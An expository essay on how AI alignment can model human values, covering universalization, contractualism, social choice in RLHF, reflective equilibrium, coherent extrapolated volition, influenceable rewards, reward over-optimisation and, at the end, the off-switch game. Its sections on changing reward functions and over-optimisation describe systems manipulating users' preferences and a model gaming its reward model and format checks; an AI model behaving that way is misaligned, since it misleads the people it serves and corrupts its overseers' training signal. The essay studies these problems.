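People also judge actions for which there is no established rule. In *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment*, Sydney Levine, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) proposed that people sometimes do this by asking, "What if everybody did that?" In their model, "everybody" means everyone who would want to do it, and an action becomes less acceptable as the consequences of all of them doing it get worse.

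Suppose the writing circle can read two extra chapters a week, and Ben wants to submit one. If only Ben is interested, the model rates this as acceptable. If six members are interested, it doesn't, even if the other five have decided not to submit anything and Ben's chapter would cause no trouble. A model based only on actual consequences would rate his submission the same way in both cases.

Levine and colleagues tested this with stories, including one about a fishing community where a powerful new hook is harmless if a few people use it but destroys the fish stock if many do. Adults judged one person's harmless use of the hook less acceptable when more people were interested in using it. Children showed a similar pattern. This suggests that people do more than add up the harm an action causes, at least in hypothetical cases with a threshold like this one.

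Counting only interested people also deals with an old objection to universalising, which is that it makes becoming a novelist wrong because everyone would starve if nobody farmed. Few people want to write novels full time, so the model doesn't classify it as wrong. But the result still depends on how we describe the action. Ben could describe his as "submit an extra chapter about a lighthouse", which very few people want to do, so the model needs a rule for which details count.

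### Cheaper approximations to an agreement

Contractualism is the view that moral principles are those that people would agree on through a fair process. Because people consent to the principles, nobody simply imposes values on anyone else. The parties can also agree on different principles for different kinds of AI system. But real deliberation is slow, and imagining it in full takes a lot of computation. An agent is resource-rational if it balances the accuracy of its reasoning against the time and computation it takes. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems, like people, use shortcuts such as universalising, which takes less time than asking everyone.

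Suppose Carl is about to go into hospital and wants the circle to read two of his chapters this week instead of one. Anna could:

- apply the usual rule of one chapter each, which takes no thought but ignores his reason for asking;
- ask what would happen if everyone in a similar position did the same;
- imagine what the members would say if they discussed his case;
- call a meeting, which is the most reliable method but might finish after Carl has left.

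A resource-rational agent would use the rule for routine requests and save the meeting for important or unusual ones. The proposal cites recent evidence from cognitive science that people use a range of such approximations when their decisions affect others. It also acknowledges that these shortcuts may be less suited to other moral targets, such as virtue ethics or a religious doctrine.

The main difficulty is knowing when a shortcut has gone wrong. An agent that applies a rule can't tell how far the result is from the ideal agreement without working out that agreement, which is the work the rule was meant to avoid. Its designers could work out a sample of cases in full to check its decisions, but a sample is most likely to miss unusual cases. An imagined agreement also depends on what the agent believes about the people involved. If Anna wrongly thinks that nobody minds extra reading, she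 will imagine everyone agreeing to it.

### Social choice and human feedback

A company that trains one reward model on many people's comparisons is combining their preferences, and a single Bradley–Terry model in effect combines them by a vote. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argued for treating this as a problem in social choice.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) examined which axioms such models satisfy. One axiom, Pareto optimality, requires a model to rank *A* above *B* if everyone prefers *A*. Another, pairwise majority consistency, requires a model to follow the majority on every pair if the majority preferences form a ranking. Ge and colleagues proved that the Bradley–Terry model and broad generalisations of it fail basic axioms when the reward must be a weighted sum of an answer's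 features.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose 60% of writers give honesty a weight of 3 and kindness a weight of 1, while the other 40% do the reverse. A company that trains a program to comment on manuscripts asks them two questions:

| Choice | Difference in honesty | Difference in kindness | Share choosing the first comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* rather than *B* | +2 | −1 | 60% |
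| *C* rather than *D* | −1 | +2 | 40% |

Let *h* and *k* be the weights that the Bradley–Terry model gives to honesty and kindness. The model fits these answers exactly when 2*h* − *k* = 0.41 and 2*k* − *h* = −0.41, which gives *h* = 0.14 and *k* = −0.14. It will therefore score the less kind of two equally honest comments higher, although every writer would choose the kinder one. Asking the writers about such a pair would correct this model, but a company can ask about only a tiny share of the answers its system might give.

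Ge and colleagues also developed alternatives with better guarantees by adapting a voting rule to rewards that are weighted sums. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violated Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model on artificial and real data. The method covers only linear rewards, and the paper leaves open how to extend it to more complex models or run it efficiently with many options.

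### How much satisfaction a method can lose

Axioms show that a method can go wrong, but not how much people lose when it does. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss by a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. In the earlier example of hobbyists and writers facing a deadline, the ratio is 4 to 0.6, or about 6.7, if the company always gives the comment that won the vote.

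They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap between utilities multiplied by *β*, so a higher *β* means fewer errors. They compare ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback with Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy whose answers people would choose over any other policy's at least half the time. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) points out that this corresponds to Fishburn's maximal lotteries.

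The Nash method has a distortion of (½ + *o*(1))*β*, where *o*(1) shrinks towards zero as *β* grows, and no method can guarantee a lower distortion. For large *β*, ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback has a distortion of about *β* or more, roughly twice as high. The difference becomes exponential under the usual requirement that the trained system stay close to the original model. The ordinary method's distortion can be unlimited if the answers in each comparison are not independent draws from the same source.

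The guarantee gets worse as people make fewer errors, because comparisons without errors show the order of each person's preferences but not their strength.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show that existing assistants are half as good as they could be. Distortion also measures average utility on a common scale from 0 to 1, so it assumes an answer to the dispute about comparing utilities. A method with low distortion might still treat a small group badly. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* by Daniel Halpern and colleagues (2025), cited in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), offers one response. It trains several reward functions and aims for the share of functions that prefer *A* to *B* to match the share of people who do. This preserves disagreement, but a system that gives everyone the same answer still has to choose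 one.

### Fair principles instead of true ones

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that designers of AI should look for fair principles rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. He doubts that any existing theory contains the whole truth, since each has implausible implications in some cases or leaves too much undecided. Even if someone found the true theory, they could not convince everyone of it by evidence and argument, because reasonable people disagree about values. Building it into powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel instead asks how people who disagree about morality could fairly choose principles for AI, and considers three methods.

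One way to find terms of agreement is to look for principles that people already support for different reasons, such as human rights. A Christian and an atheist may both oppose torture without agreeing on why it is wrong. But people who accept the same right often disagree about how to apply it. Two supporters of free expression may want a chatbot to give opposite answers to the same question about a religious insult.

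Another method is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. Binmore (2007) argues that all the fairness norms people use in daily life share this structure. Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about what people would choose behind the veil. Suppose one arrangement gives nine people a utility of 10 and a tenth person 0, while another gives all ten people 6. Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being any of the ten, so she takes the first arrangement, which averages 9. Rawls's chooser protects herself against the worst position, so she takes the second.

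The third method is to combine people's views by voting or some other form of social choice. Arrow's theorem implies that any such method lacks some property that many people would want from a fair procedure. Combining preferences also leaves out the arguments behind them. Edelman and colleagues describe a dispute in which one group defends free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another would limit harmful speech to protect human dignity. A record of preferences shows only that the groups rank the policies differently, just as people might rank ice cream flavors differently. For the same reason, it doesn't show whether a society's rejection of slavery was more than an arbitrary change in taste.

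Critics can therefore object that choosing a fair procedure requires as much moral judgement as choosing a moral theory. All three methods assume that people are free and equal, which someone who believes in a natural hierarchy would deny. Defenders can reply, without claiming that fairness is neutral, that people need to agree only on principles for a particular technology, not on how to live, so there is less to disagree about. This is plausible for a program that comments on manuscripts, but the principles for a system that advises governments on war or abortion would have to cover many of the questions that already divide people.

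## Values under reflection and change

An agreement about values can become outdated when the people who made it change their minds. A theory of values therefore has to specify which of their views count: what they value now, what they would value with more information, or what they will come to value. These can differ widely. For example, one person smokes and wishes he didn't. Another is an atheist who is about to join a church that will become the centre of her life. A third is about to start watching videos that a recommender system picks to keep him watching, and he will become a conspiracy theorist.

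| Person | Values now | Would value with more information | Will come to value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | Smoking, and not wanting to smoke | Probably the same, since he knows the risks | Being free of cigarettes if he quits, or smoking without guilt if he stops trying |
| Ben's sister | A life without religion | Depends on what counts as information | Her faith |
| Bob | Staying away from conspiracy videos | The same | Watching more of them |

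If we go by current values, Carl's conflict stays unresolved and the sister's conversion is a loss. Going by what people would want with more information protects Bob, since the theories are false, but it doesn't help Carl. A believer would count the experience of prayer as information and an atheist might not, so they would disagree about what a better-informed version of the sister would want. If we go by future values, we can't distinguish her case from Bob's, because both object to the change beforehand and approve of it afterwards. To treat them differently, we have to consider how the change happened, for example whether the person went looking for it or a company steered them towards it.

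### Reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium is a method for improving a person's views by working from the views she already has. Nelson Goodman proposed it for principles of inference, and Rawls named it and brought it into ethics, as Beisbart and Brun recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (2024). A person looks for principles that account for her judgements, revises judgements that don't fit, and repeats both steps until her principles and judgements agree.

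Critics have complained that this is too vague to evaluate. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answered with a model that a computer can run. A topic is a fixed set of sentences and their negations, together with the logical relations between them. The person's commitments *C* are the sentences she accepts, and they may contain hidden contradictions. Her theory *T* is a consistent set of principles, and its content is everything that follows from them. Three measures score the combination:

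- *Account* falls when the theory contradicts her commitments, fails to imply them, or implies things she hasn't accepted.
- *Systematicity* rises when fewer principles imply more sentences.
- *Faithfulness* falls when she denies or drops commitments from her starting set, *C*₀. Adding new ones costs nothing.

The total score is a weighted sum:

*Z* = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

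The person chooses the theory with the highest score given her commitments, then the commitments with the highest score given that theory, and repeats this until neither changes.

One of the paper's examples has seven sentences, which we can fill in with Anna's views about friendship. Two possible principles are "never deceive a friend" (honesty) and "do whatever makes a friend happiest in the long run" (happiness). The other five sentences are judgements, and Anna starts with all five.

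| Anna should | Honesty implies | Happiness implies |
|---|---|---|
| Own up to losing a page of Ben's manuscript | Yes | Nothing |
| Tell Ben his printed novel is dull, if he asks | Yes | No |
| Tell Ben about faults in a draft | Yes | Yes |
| Secretly let Ben win at chess on his birthday | No | Yes |
| Visit Ben when he is ill | Nothing | Yes |

The process then runs as follows:

1. Anna adopts happiness as a principle, and adds owning up about the page as a second principle because happiness doesn't imply it.
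2. She brings her commitments into line with this theory. She now rejects honesty as a principle and thinks she shouldn't tell Ben that his printed novel is dull.
3. She drops the second principle, since a theory with one principle is more systematic.
4. She drops the judgement that she should own up, since her theory no longer implies it. Nothing changes after that.

We can reproduce these steps with formulas. Let account be 1 − (*p*/7)², where *p* increases by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply, and by 0.3 for each implication on which Anna has no view. Let faithfulness be 1 − (*q*/7)², where *q* is the number of starting commitments she has denied or dropped. Let systematicity be 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*m*)², where *n* is the number of principles and *m* is the number of sentences in their content. The total score rises from 0.970 after the first step to 0.987,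 0.991 and 0.992. In the last step, the increase in account adds 0.0071 to the score and the decrease in faithfulness subtracts 0.0061.

### What the simulations found

Every run of the model ends, because there are finitely many combinations of commitments and theories and the score never falls. But a run can stop at a combination that isn't the best available, since each step improves only the theory or only the commitments. To see how often this happens, Beisbart and colleagues ran the seven-sentence example from 500 random sets of starting commitments. In 95% of the runs, the endpoint had the highest possible score. In 75% of those, the theory also implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else, which they call a full equilibrium. When they instead varied the weights at random, 88% of the runs reached the highest possible score, and 65% of those were full equilibria.

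These figures show that the method can be made precise and often works on a small, tidy problem, but not that it leads people to the same conclusions. In Anna's example, honesty plus visiting Ben would have scored as well in the first step as happiness plus owning up. The model breaks the tie at random, so two people with identical starting views can end up with opposite principles. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated whole communities in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* and found that, even when every member was certain to reach an equilibrium, it was surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

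Anna has also lost her initial judgement that she should own up to losing Ben's page. No argument persuaded her it was wrong; she dropped it because it didn't fit. Philosophers such as Richard Brandt have made the opposite complaint, that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on how much weight faithfulness gets. They report that a range of weights around theirs gives the same results, but with the formulas above, moving just 0.02 of the weight from systematicity to faithfulness would make Anna keep her judgement.

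They leave open whether the method, the topic or the person should determine the weights. If each person can choose, the method will fit many changes of mind but give little guidance. They also ask whether a final view is justified by its score or by the process that led to it. They mostly assume that the score matters, but anyone who objects to how the videos changed Bob must hold that the process matters too.

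### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) applies the idea of improved values to everyone. An AI system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. It would then find the desires that converge across humanity and use them to form its utility function.

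This is a semiformal definition. It names the starting point, the improvements, the test and the output, but it leaves at least these matters unspecified:

- *Who counts.* "Humanity" might or might not include small children, the dead or people not yet born.
- *What each improvement means.* Carl wishes he were a non-smoker, but a fanatic may wish he were more ruthless, and the definition would seem to make him so.
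- *The order of the improvements.* Someone who first learns more and then becomes the person she wishes to be may end up different from someone who does the reverse, because learning can change what she wishes to be.
- *When to stop.* A person who has thought for a thousand years may have little in common with the one who started.
- *What convergence requires.* It could mean unanimity or a large majority, and the definition has no rule for desires that never converge.
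- *How to turn shared desires into a utility function.* People may agree that freedom and safety both matter without agreeing on how to trade one for the other.

Roger Dearnaley (2025), in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, adds that without superhuman intelligence it is very hard to know whether the process converges at all, or whether it has only one possible result. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations give some reason for doubt, but they aren't decisive because their agents didn't share the extra knowledge and upbringing that Yudkowsky imagines. Dearnaley also reports that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it, though no replacement has won wide acceptance.

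### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong's proposal of 2019 stays much closer to the present person. It aims to combine the preferences she has at about one moment into a utility function, as he discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The procedure has six main steps:

1. *Find partial preferences.* A partial preference compares two situations in the person's own mental model that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. It has a weight for how strongly she feels. Treating these comparisons as her values is a normative assumption, which Armstrong needs because behaviour alone can't reveal them.
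2. *Fill the gaps with simple hypothetical questions.* The questions shouldn't put her in an unusual state of mind, because a long interrogation can create preferences that weren't there. Answers about very unfamiliar situations get less weight.
3. *Sort the preferences.* Some are about the world and some are about the kind of person she is. Others are meta-preferences, which are about her other preferences, such as wanting to be more generous. A further group concerns the synthesis itself, such as wanting the result to respect simple principles.
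4. *Apply the meta-preferences from the top down.* The highest level adjusts the weights of the level below, and so on. Preferences about the synthesis can change the procedure along the way.
5. *Generalise and add.* An algorithm groups similar preferences, extends each group to cover all situations, puts them on a common scale and adds them up by weight.
6. *Check the result.* People or an AI system compare it with broad standards that were hard to include earlier, above all that it must not be a disaster.

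The procedure can correct mistakes about facts. If Anna wants to date a man only because she wrongly thinks it would make her happy and respected, the procedure counts her wish for happiness and respect, and would favor not dating him. It can also help with Carl, whose wish to be free of cigarettes lowers the weight of his craving. But a meta-preference doesn't automatically override other desires. A weak wish to fit in need not outweigh a strong love for someone, so Carl's result depends on how strong his two desires are.

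The result can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose Anna gives kindness a weight of 6, honesty 4 and loyalty 1. She would like to ignore minor concerns and take neglected ones more seriously, which we can interpret as dropping any value below 15% of the total and doubling the smallest weight. If she drops minor concerns first, loyalty disappears and honesty, now the smallest weight, doubles to 8 and outweighs kindness. If she doubles the smallest weight first, loyalty rises to 2 and survives, and kindness remains the most important. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes Armstrong's procedure as one that updates itself after each level, so an early choice can affect everything below it.

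Armstrong combines meta-preferences on the same level before applying them, but someone still has to assign the levels. He also leaves open how to handle most meta-preferences that refer to each other in a circle. He accepts that many versions of the procedure are possible and hopes the differences won't matter much. A strong preference against killing everyone, for example, should push every version away from that outcome. This is a reasonable defence against catastrophe, but it doesn't settle whether honesty or kindness comes first for Anna.

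Generalising is also difficult. Anna may value conscious happiness but have no idea whether a particular machine is conscious, and she can't find out by fitting a curve to her other opinions. Armstrong estimated at least a 10% chance that his approach could lead to safe AI.

He aims for a utility function because he expects people's preferences to become fixed soon anyway and thinks utility functions are more stable than other kinds of preference. He suggests that if people rejected the result simply because a machine had told them what they wanted, a system might subtly steer them towards it, provided it was safe. This would defeat the purpose for someone who values the right to change her mind.

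### An evolutionary alternative

Dearnaley proposes to define human values through evolutionary psychology instead of extrapolation. The definition would cover the moral intuitions that humans share because of how they evolved, such as a sense of fairness and a horror of incest. He argues that these intuitions give only an approximate partial ordering of outcomes. They clearly rule out killing everyone, but many utility functions are compatible with them, and culture and individuals fill in the rest.

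The main attraction is that the theory explains when these intuitions are likely to mislead people. Evolution shaped them for particular conditions, so we can expect errors in new ones. Dearnaley's chief example is the intuition that an intelligent machine deserves moral consideration. He argues that this intuition evolved for dealing with other evolved beings, which have their own interests, and that applying it to an AI system built to care only about people is a mistake.

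He judges it a mistake by the standard of evolutionary fitness, and he says explicitly that he is giving practical advice, not making a moral claim. But people who use contraception to have no children also act against their evolutionary fitness, and few would conclude that they are wrong about what they value. A designer therefore needs another standard to decide which mismatches count as errors. Evolutionary history can even undermine the intuitions themselves. Some arguments use the evolutionary origins of values to challenge them, and *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what these arguments imply for alignment.

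Evolutionary psychology, like other accounts of where values come from, might explain why Ben's sister and Bob changed, but not which of those changes to welcome. In later discussion, Dearnaley accepted that reflection lets people go beyond what evolution gave them, and that this capacity is itself an adaptation.

### When the system can change the reward

Extrapolation asks what a person would value under better conditions. An AI system that spends years with someone also affects what she will actually value. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by adding the person's cognitive state, *θ*, to a Markov decision process. It includes her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she evaluates events. Each *θ* has its own reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub>, and the system's action *a* affects both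 the world and the person:

*T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*)

Adding *θ* to the state lets the system predict how the person will change, but it doesn't determine which version of her should judge an action. A case is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every version of her that the system could bring about.

In their main example, Bob at first values being shown a conspiracy video at −100. Once the videos have changed him, he values it at 100. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to him throughout. If a system adds up his reactions as they occur, its total is −100 after the first step, 0 after the second and positive from the third onwards, so over any period longer than two steps it will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. This sum assumes that we can compare the earlier and later Bob's rewards, which is as doubtful as comparing two people's utilities. If the earlier Bob's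 objection counted as −200, the system would need only one more step for its total to become positive.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Who judges the system's actions | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
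| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old values |
| Natural shifts | The people she might have become without the system | Can't aim for improvements beyond that, and may still manipulate |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how she would have changed | Blocks teaching and therapy that change what she values |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Misses later harm |
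| Privileged reward | One version chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the system could bring about | Often permits only inaction |

A system that judges outcomes by a person's initial values can still have reason to change her. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he becomes one he will hate it. A system that serves his initial values pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then values each further step at −10. The same objective would keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if the system started serving him after the videos had changed him. Coherent extrapolated volition is a privileged reward in this scheme, and it can have the same problem as in Derek's case, because pursuing what an ideal version of someone wants may turn the actual person into someone else.

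Planning less far ahead isn't a reliable solution either. A system that looks only one step ahead can't carry out a slow campaign of persuasion, but it will still use clickbait, which pleases users now and disappoints them later. Carroll and colleagues prove a partial converse for people with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change between them. If the average long-run reward after the change is higher than any available without it, a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will always cause the change.

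ParetoUD, their own proposal, avoids comparing rewards between versions of a person. A policy *π* qualifies only if every version expects at least as much reward from it as from a system that does nothing:

EU<sub>θ</sub>(*π*) ≥ EU<sub>θ</sub>(*π*<sub>noop</sub>) for every *θ*

Among the policies that qualify, the system chooses one that is Pareto optimal for the different versions of the person. This allows help that every version welcomes, but it also gives a veto to any version the system could create. If some possible Bob would be angry about accurate news, the system may not show it to him. With Bob's numbers, doing nothing is the only policy that qualifies.

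We can't determine from the mathematics alone which changes to permit. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe a case in which the influence seems good. Ben's sister could have the same rewards as Bob, with visits to a church in place of videos. An objective that protects Bob from the recommender system would also stop a system from helping her explore a faith she will be glad to have found.

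These examples are small and invented, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose values are changing without a theory of how to do it. They also note that their model's reward functions can't directly evaluate a change from one *θ* to another, so the model can't represent Bob minding that he was manipulated even if he ends up content.

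### Preferences as a state to control

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to fill part of this gap with explicit limits on how a system may change someone. They divide a person's preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and abstract values. These layers form *θ*, which is now one of several state variables. The others are the world, *x*, and the person's beliefs about it, *b*. Besides the system's action *a*, the model includes the design of the interaction, *m*, such as how an app frames its options:

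(*x*<sub>t+1</sub>, *θ*<sub>t+1</sub>, *b*<sub>t+1</sub>) ~ P(· | *x*<sub>t</sub>, *θ*<sub>t</sub>, *b*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>, *m*<sub>t</sub>)

The system tries to improve its estimate of the person's well-being over the whole trajectory, within five constraints:

- *Inner coherence*: the total conflict between her layers stays below a limit.
- *Reflective endorsement*: at the end, she doesn't regret the trajectory by more than a set amount.
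- *Bounded influence*: her preferences don't move too far from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- *Epistemic integrity*: the system doesn't increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences.
- *Empowerment*: the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

Kanwal and Tran call these meta-preferences, but unlike Armstrong's, they come from the designer and need not be the person's own. Together they distinguish between cases more finely than any of the eight objectives. Bob's transformation would be acceptable under reflective endorsement alone, because the final Bob is the judge. It fails the test of epistemic integrity because the videos give him many false beliefs. A system could still help Ben's sister find a church if it told her the truth and didn't rush her.

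The formula for bounded influence has problems, though. It measures the distance between a person's expected preferences under the system and under the baseline, so a system that was equally likely to make Bob a fanatic of the left or of the right could leave his expected politics unchanged and satisfy the constraint. The formula also adds up the distance at every step. If a good teacher shifts what a student values by 0.1 for life, the total exceeds a budget of 5 after 50 steps, so the constraint eventually rules out any lasting change. Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline in education, which would help, but the designer then has to decide which human influence is acceptable.

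They present the framework as a sketch and leave the measures, limits and baseline for others to specify. They acknowledge that no intervention is an inadequate baseline for addiction, because the person's existing path is already harmful. Carl's case is harder still, because a system could reduce the conflict between his layers either by helping him to quit or by helping him to stop minding that he smokes. It could do either without telling him anything false, and he might end up content in both cases. The constraints can therefore allow both, and the system would have to choose by estimating his well-being, which requires a view about how much his health matters if he no longer cares about it.

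## Using a model of values in an AI system

Developers can use a model of values as a training signal that rewards some behaviours over others. They can also build a system that starts out uncertain about what a person values and learns this while working for her. Or they can test a finished system against the model.

### Training a reward model

Training on human feedback usually starts with comparisons. Suppose a company wants its program to write good comments on manuscripts. It can proceed as follows:

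1. The program writes two comments on the same chapter, and a rater picks the better one.
2. After many such choices, the company trains a second network, the reward model, to give each comment a score *r*. Training reduces a penalty of −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.69 if the two scores are equal and 0.31 if the chosen comment scores 1 higher.
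3. The program writes comments on new chapters, and reinforcement learning raises the average of *r* minus *βD*. Here *D* measures how far the program's probabilities have moved from where they started, and *β* determines how much that distance counts.

The best policy for the third step multiplies each comment's original probability by exp(*r*/*β*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the program originally flatters 80% of the time and criticises tactfully 20% of the time, and the reward model scores criticism 1 point higher. If *β* is 1, the program will criticise 40% of the time. If *β* is 0.2, it will criticise 97% of the time. A low *β* therefore makes the program follow the reward model closely, even where the model is wrong.

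The second step treats values as hidden causes of choices, and the third treats them as a utility function to maximise. Both steps assume that one score per comment suits everyone, so disagreement among raters is in effect settled by vote. The score also measures how a comment looks to a rater, not whether it helps the writer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that raters can be fooled into approving of unhelpful answers. They add that a system trained to produce highly rated single replies has little reason to ask what the user wants.

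### Written principles, rubrics and graders

Comparisons are now only part of the process. Many developers first write down how a model should behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company turned such principles into rewards for Beam, a language model that anyone can download.

Beam's principles list named values in three tiers, in a rough order of priority. Safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant are invariants, which no instruction may override. Accuracy and following instructions are commitments that the model should always try to uphold. Helpfulness covers defaults that apply unless someone asks for something else. The rewards rely on more specific assumptions, which vary by type of task. In the table, a "judge" is another model that grades the answers.

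| Task | Reward | Theory of values it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer, 0 for a wrong one | A utility for each outcome |
| Instructions with many requirements | 1 if a judge finds that the answer meets every item in a rubric, otherwise 0 | Requirements that don't trade off |
| Professional documents | 1 if the weighted score on a rubric reaches a threshold, otherwise 0 | Named criteria with weights, and a minimum standard |
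| Open-ended conversation | 0 to 1, depending on how strongly a judge prefers the answer to a fixed alternative | A hidden quality that people perceive imperfectly |

The reward for factual questions works like the gambles that von Neumann and Morgenstern used to measure utility. Declining to answer earns 0.5, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above one half. If declining earned 0.8, the model would need to be 80% sure. The developers' choice of 0.5 is therefore a judgement about how bad a wrong answer is compared with an unhelpful one.

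Tasks that give instructions with many requirements have about 22 rubric items on average. Reflection found that an all-or-nothing reward, given only when an answer meets every item, produced more fully correct answers than a reward that averaged the item scores. This result is evidence about how to train a model, but it doesn't show whether people would accept a small lapse on one item in exchange for a better answer overall.

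For conversation, human raters score answers on nine attributes, such as clarity and tone, and say which of two answers they prefer. The company uses these ratings to calibrate its judges. It found that a single factor, "quality", explained most of the variation in the ratings and correlated at 0.95 with overall preference, which fits the Bradley–Terry model. However, five people label each pair, and the official label is the average of the three who agree most, so if two of the five want something different from an assistant, the label mostly excludes their view.

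The tiers also become less strict in training. Tasks for different principles go into one mixture. Factual questions make up about 3% of it. The mixture doesn't force a model to consider safety first. Whether the model does depends on the examples and how well it generalises from them.

### Over-optimisation

A reward that only approximates what people want can be useful at first and harmful later. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analysed what happens when the reward leaves something out. In their example, the designer of a recommendation system cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four quantities can't add up to more than 100. The designer can't easily measure diversity or well-being, so the system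 maximises only ad revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | What the system maximises | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designer would be pleased halfway through but would end up worse off than if she had never switched the system on.

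Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss has no limit for any reward that depends on only some of the attributes, if the omitted ones can fall much further. Their main condition is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns usually ensure this, but if revenue and diversity were perfect substitutes, the system could trade one for the other forever without harm. The theorem also assumes that the system never stops optimising, so it doesn't show how soon the damage begins.

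One remedy is to forbid the system from changing the attributes that its reward omits. Any gain in the reward is then a real gain, but somebody has to know which attributes to protect. Another remedy is to update the reward regularly so that it covers the attributes that matter most at the time. This works if the system doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't stop them from changing its reward.

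A reward can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a slight reward for a means to a goal can cause severe misalignment. Suppose a program helps Ben with his writing. Each novel takes him 1,000 days to finish and is worth 100 points, so finishing novels earns an average of 0.1 points a day. If the designer adds 5 points for each day of research, a program that maximises its average reward will keep Ben researching forever.

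Reflection reports several cases from its own training. In the first version of its conversation training, the model's scores on a separate test rose early and then collapsed as it exploited its reward model. Another reward had five levels and favoured confident correct answers over hedged ones. The judge inferred confidence from wording, and the model learned to exploit this, so the company replaced that reward with the three-level one in the table. When only a program checked constraints such as length or format, the model met them without doing the task.

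The company also estimated how such behaviour spreads. If *s* is the share of answers that show the behaviour and *g* is its advantage in reward, measured in standard deviations, the log-odds of the behaviour change at a rate proportional to *gs*(1 − *s*). A trick that appears in 1% of answers therefore initially spreads about 25 times more slowly than one that appears in half of them, so developers can easily miss it in a short trial. Predictions from a related equation for reward, fitted to a single run, had a correlation of 0.79 with the gains in 318 runs.

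Reflection collects new human ratings every two weeks to keep its judges accurate. Raters gave most weight to coverage when the model was weak, but cared more about focus as it improved. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, since the attribute that matters most changes as the system improves. The final judge predicted that people would prefer Beam to a rival model 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred it 56.3% of the time. The close match suggests that the judge was still accurate, although it is a single comparison by the developer.

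### Assistance games and the off switch

A system that treats its reward as final has no reason to accept corrections to it. An assistance game instead makes the system uncertain about the reward. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*ₕ, *a*ᵣ; *θ*), which depends on the state, both their actions and a parameter *θ* that represents what the person wants. The person knows *θ*, but the assistant starts with only a probability distribution over the possible values of *θ* and learns more from what the person does. As *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* explains, this differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning because the person can adapt to the assistant, for example by teaching it.

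*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to work out when a machine would let someone switch it off. Suppose Ben's assistant program is ready to send his novel to a publisher. It calculates a 60% chance that he considers the novel finished. Sending it is worth 10 to him if he does and −20 if he doesn't. Ben knows which is true.

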